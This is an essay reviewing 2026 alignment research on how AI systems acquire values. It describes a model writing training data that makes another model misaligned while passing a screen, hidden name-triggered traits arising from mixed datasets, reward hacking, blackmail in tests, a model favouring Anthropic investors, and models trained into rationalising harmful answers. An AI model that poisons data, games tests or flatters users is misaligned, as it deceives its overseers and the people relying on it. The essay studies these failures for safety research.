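If training can easily give a model good values, it may give it bad ones just as easily. Developers screen training data for harmful content, but the screens can miss it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned while passing an automated screen similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude succeeded, given enough attempts. However, such screens are only one of Anthropic's defences, and Claude had the unusual advantage of being able to practise against the screen.

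Adding clean data to a training set can make a model more likely to pick up an unwanted trait from the rest of the data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a harmless trait, answering in German. The researchers instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the student answered 72% of questions from "Michael" in German and none from anyone else.

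Clarke and colleagues' suggested explanation is that the first 5,000 lists always pair the name Michael with the number task, so they don't show the student which of the two goes with the hidden trait. The ordinary lists show the task without the trait, which makes the name the likelier cue. The researchers found the same pattern with misaligned behaviour.

The effect of one dataset therefore depends on the others, much as the effect of soil depended on the plant variety in Lewontin's argument. A company could test each dataset separately, find nothing wrong, and still train a model with hidden bad behavior. To catch it, the company would have to test models trained on the full mixture, and it might not know which name or phrase would trigger the behavior.

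Automated research, however, offers some hope. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and cheating on tasks. Teams of five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt.

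For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had not seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on larger models. The agents beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which people had proposed ideas. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

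Reducing a fault is also different from removing it. Chen and colleagues measure progress like this:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

In two of their comparisons for flattery, this share was only 23% and 29% with the full system. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The experiment shows that AI can speed up work on faults that researchers already know how to measure. The hidden habits in Clarke and colleagues' experiment are harder to work on because a test may never trigger them.

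### If values come from the environment, is alignment easy?

People sometimes argue that if an AI system learns its values, developers only have to teach it good ones. The argument needs several steps:

1. An AI system gets its values from its environment.
2. Developers control that environment.
3. They know what a given experience will teach.
4. The values will last.
5. Developers can check whether the system has them.
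6. So it is easy to give an AI system good values.

Suppose the first step is true. Developers have far more control over a model's environment than parents have over a child's, since they can choose every document in its training data. But pretraining can involve trillions of tokens, far more than anyone could read. Many teams also start with a model that someone else pretrained, so they cannot change its original data. After release, users and other AI agents supply much of the model's input. Vaid's experiments showed that an agent's behaviour could change greatly when a single teammate's cheat was accepted.

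The third step is weaker still. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that general misalignment fitted the training data better than a narrow version and was more robust to small changes. The network's inductive bias therefore helped to turn a limited lesson into a broad one. Good lessons may spread in the same way, as the advice data did, but a developer has to know in advance which lessons will spread and how far.

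Anthropic had limited the wider harm from cheating on programming tasks by telling a model during training that cheating was allowed. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to teach a model the same idea beforehand, with about 56,000 documents that described such cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The attempt went wrong, even though the model seemed convinced. It spoke well of cheating, defended its view in debates and approved of its own cheating answers.

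When the researchers then rewarded the model for cheating, it became *more* misaligned than models that had not read the documents, scoring 0.37–0.55 across runs, against 0.25–0.36. A direct instruction during training still worked. In another test, documents that linked cheating with ethical positions not previously associated with it did steer the model as planned. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

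Whether values last seems to depend on what later training rewards. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests that had been reworded in a particular way. After 60 training steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, compared with 60% for the models with constitutions. After 120 steps, there was little difference between them.

The constitution still had some influence on these models. In 92% of their harmful answers, they first reasoned that their rules did not apply, in one case because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this in only 34% of its harmful answers. Training had taught the models to make excuses for breaking their rules, as people do when they want to break a principle without giving it up.

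Milder conditions can also undo values that a model learned from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that small amounts of conflicting data could override such values. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same approach, and according to Jose and Stastny the effects often did not survive further post-training. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, however, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. This is compatible with the other results because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which fitted the constitution.

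Developers can therefore protect a model's values to some extent by choosing rewards that do not conflict with them. They can also stop training sooner. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code for 40 steps became misaligned, but stopping at step 8 preserved both the skill and the good behaviour. But stopping early will not help if the skill takes longer to learn than the bad character.

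Checking whether an AI has the intended values may be the hardest step in steering them. Jose and Stastny's model passed every test of whether it held the belief they had taught it, but the tests didn't predict how it would change. Training a model on scenarios like those in a test can also make the test useless. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its blackmail test, the model's blackmail rate fell to almost zero. But in very different situations, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained this way.

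Some failures are easy to miss unless someone looks for them. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, reports that when a user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst, but it did not do this when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. A person who asked only one version of the question would have had no reason to suspect a bias.

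Rare failures are a problem even for honest, well-designed tests. Suppose a system does something dangerous once in every 10,000 situations. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen tests will all miss it is:

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

If the system then handles a million requests a day, it will do something dangerous about 100 times a day, assuming the tests are a fair sample of real use. A hidden behavior triggered by one phrase would be even harder to find.

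Researchers are developing tests of motives as well as actions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses documents to give models contrasting beliefs, which could reveal whether a model behaves well because it expects a reward. The method is promising, but it works only if the documents change what the model really believes, and Jose and Stastny's results give some reason to doubt that they always do.

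### If values are built in, is alignment hopeless?

The opposite argument says that if built-in structure determines values, nothing developers teach can make an AI system good. It also needs several steps:

1. A system's built-in structure determines its values.
2. Developers cannot control that structure.
3. They cannot tell in advance what values it will produce, or those values will be bad.
4. Later training cannot correct them.
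5. So developers cannot give an AI system good values.

The first step is false for today's language models, at least in this strong form, since Tice and colleagues greatly changed their networks' choices with text alone.

If an AI's values were largely built in, developers could still influence them, but they would have to put more of their effort into design. Engineers choose a network's architecture and learning rule, whereas nobody chooses a child's genes for curiosity or fear in that way. McCoy and Griffiths showed that researchers can even prepare starting weights that make certain language patterns easier to learn. People have also changed animals' built-in tendencies without understanding their brains, as breeders did when they produced tame foxes.

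A better reason for pessimism is that nobody knows how to write a drive that reliably produces concern for people, and a design that works in a weak system might have very different results in a powerful one. This supports caution about the third step but doesn't show that built-in values must be bad. A well-chosen drive could make a system safer by rewarding honesty even when the system meets bad examples.

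The fourth step is mistaken because an outcome with a built-in cause can still be changed. The diet for phenylketonuria works without changing anyone's genes. Similarly, the network in Soligo and colleagues' experiment tended to learn general misalignment from narrow data, but they did not have to remove this bias to change the result. When they added a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour, the network could learn narrow misalignment instead.

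Some built-in tendencies might resist every correction that researchers try, and they would be as hard to check for as learned ones. LeCun intends fixed drives to be ones that training cannot weaken, but then training could not repair them either, so developers would need to find any mistake before the system became able to stop them from changing its design.
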